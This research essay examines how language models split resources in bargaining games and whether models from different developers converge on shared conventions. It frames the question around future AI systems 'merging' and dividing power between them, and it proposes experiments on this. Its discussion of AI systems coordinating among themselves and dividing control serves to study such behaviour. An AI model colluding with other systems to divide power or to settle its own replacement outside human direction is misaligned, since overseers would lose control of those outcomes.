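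OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, played against choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. They behaved most like the cooperative player. With the ordinary prompt, the two models averaged 28.2 points at the lowest reasoning setting, 28.3 at the middle one and 29.0 at the highest. Prompting GPT-oss-120B to be greedy lowered its own average from 28.5 to 27.3 and its partner's from 32.0 to 31.5.

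In the dictator game, the giver loses every point given away, and careful reasoning makes that loss clear. Leaving a nearby disk to the other player, by contrast, avoids a penalty. Longer reasoning may therefore reduce generosity but preserve useful conventions, as the theory of selfish bargainers predicts. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and the students could not respond to what the model did. Still, it suggests that a drop in giving is weak evidence about whether two systems would keep a convention that protected both of them.

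### Where the habit comes from

Drescher hopes to influence AI through public text, so it matters when in training a model picks up its habits. *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bhattacharya, Svedas and colleagues, 2025) built tests around a one-shot ultimatum game and open-ended Nash bargaining. According to Singh's *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), that paper shows that fairness in these models emerges from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. That would favour Drescher's plan, since people could add examples to the text.

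Li and Shirado suggest that models' cooperation comes instead from training with human feedback. A model's original data may contain every kind of response to a social dilemma, but this later training rewards the cooperative ones. They also suspect that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They test neither explanation.

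If the later training produces the habit of splitting equally, filling the internet with examples of equal splits might achieve little, because a developer could strengthen or remove the habit afterwards. Drescher's window would then stay open after the developers had settled the pretraining text, but only they could use it. Observing how finished models play games cannot show which stage produced the habit, since those models have been through both.

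Training a negotiator to maximise its own reward can change how it divides things. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained programs on human negotiations and then trained them further for reward. Singh describes the result as clear evidence that the second step destroyed the balance between the two sides. Later work makes this effect look less inevitable. Singh reports that Chawla and colleagues recovered nearly balanced outcomes by changing the training curriculum, and that Zhang, Xu and Dou's learning agents reached equitable splits when market mechanisms favoured such splits. A system trained for reward will presumably keep an equal split if its training partners punish it for taking more, and learn to take more if they concede.

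A model's partners can change its behaviour even without further training. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. GPT-4o cooperated less over time when it played with o1, and o1 cooperated more, so their behaviour grew more alike. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. So a habit that one developer instilled could weaken through contact with systems that do not share it.

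### Do models from different developers find the same point?

Two systems can use a focal point only if they both find it. Aharon and colleagues tested this with 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each with about 50 people. One set of instructions asked only for an answer, a second asked what another participant would choose, and a third asked the player to coordinate with a partner. The models answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

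The researchers measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer, then multiplied it by the number of options, so that random guessing scores about 1. For example, suppose ten players choose among four options. If seven choose the same option and the other three each choose a different one of the remaining options, the chance of a match is 42/90 and the score is 4 × 42/90, or about 1.87.

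The main comparison pooled seven models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. When simply asked for an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did, but their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people seem to have relied more on culture. The models concentrated on options that were central in some way.

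Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group, because their answers varied less. When prompted to choose whatever was most culturally relevant to humans, the mixed group coordinated as well as humans or better. A prompt to choose what was most salient to humans had little effect. Two developers could therefore help their systems coordinate by agreeing to use the same well-chosen instruction.

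More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B often produced long justifications and then chose the first option in the list, although the order was random. Two systems that did this would choose different options if their lists began differently. If they shared a list, they would choose whichever terms came first, so a party that wrote the list of possible mergers could exploit this by putting its preferred terms first.

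A preference for central options would not necessarily lead to an equal split. In the earlier example, the middle of all possible divisions is 50-50, but the middle of the range that both sides prefer to war is 58-42. Two models that both chose the middle could therefore choose divisions 8 units apart.

In negotiations, models from different developers seem to have their own habits. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested whether better general reasoning would make advanced models' strategies converge in a buyer-seller game, a multi-turn ultimatum game and a resource exchange. They found that each model had its own pattern of play. Li and Shirado's results show something similar on a small scale. Three of the four direct models gave between 47 and 50 points, but among the reasoning versions, o1 gave half or nothing, while R1 and Claude usually gave around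 30. If reasoning replaces a common habit with several different ones, Drescher's and Baker's expectations could both fail, and systems could end up with neither a shared convention nor an agreed view of how power is divided.

### A test closer to a merger

The experiments leave out much of what would make a merger hard. The points are worthless to the models, and a bad deal doesn't affect them after the game. The size of the stated stakes may still matter, since Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points. In a merger, each side would hand over everything it controlled and could not correct a mistake in a later round.

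Models may also recognise the games. Textbooks and papers discuss the dictator and ultimatum games at length, so a model that gives half may be repeating what it has read about human players. Because they worried about this, Li and Shirado hid from the models that the public goods game would be repeated. Ali's representatives protected their groups' payoffs, but Ali had told them to. The result shows that the model could recognise a loss, but not that it would care about one without the instruction. Merging systems would instead bring goals that came from their training.

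The design of *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) could address some of these problems. The paper compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions that have also had later training. In its bargaining games, the amount at stake ranges from $100 to $1 million, and each player's share loses value at a different rate with every round of delay. Suppose Alice moves first, her share keeps 95% of its value each round, Bob's keeps 80%, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Rubinstein's model then gives Alice 83%. If they swap rates, she gets 21%. A player with an equal-split habit would choose 50% both times, so the design can separate habit from power. Comparing the two kinds of model can also show which stage of training produced the habit.

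A test for mergers should also vary what each side gets without a deal. With disagreement payoffs of 40 for A and 10 for B, an equal split gives A 50 units and split-the-difference gives it 65, though both sides would accept either. With payoffs of 56 and 24, half is less than A would get without a deal. This case could show whether A asks for just enough to match its alternative, as deal-me-out predicts, or also claims part of the surplus. Experimenters should run each case in two versions, one where the payoffs come from a fallback that a party chooses to take and one where they come from a breakdown that neither side controls, because the theory predicts different divisions.

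Researchers could test Drescher's plan directly by training copies of the same base model on different conventions. One group would learn from negotiations that end 50-50, another from ones that end 60-40, and a third would get no extra examples. The 60-40 group is essential because a model might choose 50-50 for many reasons besides the training. The researchers could then make the learned convention progressively worse for the stronger side, let the models reason for longer, or add training for reward. If the 60-40 group kept its rule under all these changes while both sides still gained from it, that would be good evidence for Drescher. If every group drifted to the division that matched its bargaining power, that would favour Baker. Varying the fraction of trained models would show whether training a third of them is enough, and pairing models from different developers would show whether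 the convention spreads beyond one family.

The wording of a test should avoid familiar games and leave the goal out of the instructions. Researchers could first train two models to pursue different goals in a simulated world, then have them negotiate the reward for a third model that would permanently replace them there. Each model would then have something to lose from a bad agreement and no way to reverse it.
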